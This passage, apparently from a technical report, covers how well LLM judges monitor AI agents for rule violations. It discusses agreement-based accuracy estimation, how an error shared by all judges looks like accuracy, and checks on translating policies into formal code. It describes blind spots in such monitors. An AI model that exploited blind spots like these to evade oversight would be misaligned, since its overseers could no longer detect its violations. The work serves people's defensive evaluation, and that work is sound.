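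A judge can also pass overall while doing poorly in one area. In a larger test with 485 items, another Qwen model met both standards under strict instructions. But on the items about following precise instructions, which are the closest to written rules, it picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons.

A run in which the agent never goes near water contains no violation of the water rule, so any flag is a false alarm. A developer can know this without interpreting the limit. A judge that never flags anything would pass every such case, so the developer also needs planted violations.

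### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

The Dawid–Skene method, which did little to improve the nine-judge panel described earlier, uses only the pattern of agreement between judges. It estimates the share of cases in each true class and each judge's error rates by looking for the values that make the observed verdicts most probable (*AGORA*, 2026).

Three judges that each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the violation rate $\theta$ and, for each judge $k$, the recall $R_k$ and the share $F_k$ of permitted runs that it flags.

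Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the equations that connect them. Let $J_k=R_k-F_k$, let $c_{jk}$ be the covariance between the verdicts of judges $j$ and $k$, and let $M$ be the equivalent quantity for all three judges together (their third central moment). If the judges' errors are independent once the truth is given, then

$$c_{jk}=\theta(1-\theta)J_jJ_k,\qquad M=\theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)J_1J_2J_3.$$

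Combining these removes the unknown $J$ values:

$$\frac{M^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}=\frac{(1-2\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

A developer can compute the left side from the verdicts alone and then solve for $\theta$. If every judge is better than chance, the sign of $M$ shows whether $\theta$ is above or below one half. The covariances then give each $J_k$, and each $F_k$ follows from that judge's flag rate, which equals $F_k+\theta J_k$.

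Two judges provide only three numbers for five unknowns. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two judges can be enough if they assess two groups of cases with different violation rates, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. Each judge's error rates must be the same in both groups. An agent's runs from before and after training would usually not meet this condition, because training changes which violations the agent commits.

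### How a shared error looks like accuracy

Independence given the truth is a strong assumption. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the agent touches water at most twice in 800, exactly three times in 120, and four or more times in 80. Three judges all read the limit as "at most three". They also make independent slips, so each flags 90 per cent of the runs with four or more touches and 5 per cent of the rest. With enough runs, the method gives the estimates in the table.

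| | Estimated from agreement | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 8% | 20% |
| Recall of each judge | 90% | 39% |
| Permitted runs flagged | 5% | 5% |

The method has correctly estimated how often the agent breaks the rule as the judges read it. Its estimates reproduce the shares of all eight patterns exactly, so the verdicts contain no sign of a problem. Adding a fourth judge that read the rule correctly and slipped as often as the others would not help. Because that judge flags third touches, the method would estimate that it flags 16 per cent of permitted runs, when it flags 5 per cent.

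In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became more dependent. When humans checked a random tenth of the cases, the error stayed at or below one point. They also show how to report a range instead of a single figure, by allowing the equations to be off by a set amount. In one simulated case, the true rate was 52.5 per cent, the estimate that assumed independence was 50.2, and the range ran from 41.3 to 59.7. But the size of the allowance can't be learned from the same verdicts, so the researchers recommend human checks as the default and use the panel only to see how much the conclusion depends on its assumptions.

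Correlation also distorts verdicts on single cases. Suppose 1 per cent of runs are violations, and three judges each have a recall of 0.90 and flag 5 per cent of permitted runs. One flag multiplies the odds of a violation by $0.90/0.05=18$, which raises its probability to about 15 per cent. Three independent flags multiply the odds by $18^3$, which raises the probability to about 98 per cent. If the judges always give the same verdict, the second and third flags add no information, and the probability stays at about 15 per cent.

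*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that adding judges doesn't necessarily solve this. Even when every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes the judges are independent can still get a constant share of cases wrong, however many judges vote. The paper's own method models how pairs of judges vote together, and it was more accurate than the standard methods on three real tasks. It could not correct the verdicts in the water example, because they already fit the assumption of independence perfectly.

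### Translating the rule into code

A judge's reading of a rule is normally hidden inside the model. Translating the rule into code makes that reading visible, but this works only for hard constraints. In the earlier example, the code shows whether the judge read the limit on the number of touches, $n$, as $n<3$ or $n\le3$.

Automatic checks on the code mostly test its form. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules, and uses a program to check for syntax errors, terms that don't fit the system, and contradictions. The condition $n\le3$ would pass all three checks. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) calls valid but wrong formulas "silent failures", and found that GPT-4o, now an old model, translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly.

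In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2 per cent of an AI agent's translations of mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean were valid code, but only 57.7 per cent had the right meaning. The second figure depends partly on the model that graded the meaning. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, a later review attributed only 4 of its 54 rejections to translation errors, so a translator can become too good for its checker to grade reliably.

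Exceptions are a particular problem. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 software requirements five times each. On a single attempt, accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2. One requirement allowed manual override except under two special conditions, and the models translated it correctly only 17 per cent of the time. A typical attempt was

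$$\text{always: if neither condition holds, then override is allowed next.}$$

This formula doesn't restrict what happens when one of the conditions holds, so it remains true even if the system then allows an override. Different models made the same mistake, so comparing their translations would often have missed it.

Back-translation is one way to check that a formal rule means the same as the original policy. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model receives only the formal rule and describes it in English, and the system compares the description with the policy. If the model also had the policy, it might copy a phrase such as "less than three" instead of describing the rule. But the check will miss an error if the model that compares the two texts treats "at most three" as equivalent to "less than three".

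*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* provides the best evidence for this kind of check. Its system translated 95.7 per cent of 714 access-control sentences faithfully and made errors in the other 31. Back-translation and a few simple rules flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 errors. Three of the five missed errors had lost a condition but otherwise stayed close to the original wording. Because the same model had written and checked the translations, the researchers repeated the check with a model from another family. The second model caught 24 of the 31 errors, and the two together caught 27, only one more than the first model alone.

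Formal tools can then derive exactly what the translated rules imply, as the solvers in NAF-Bench do, but they can't check whether the translation matches what the author meant. The author can check this without reading any code. For the water rule, the developer would run the program on two, three and four touches and show the author the three verdicts. If the program contains $n\le3$, it will pass the run with three touches, and the author can say that this is wrong.
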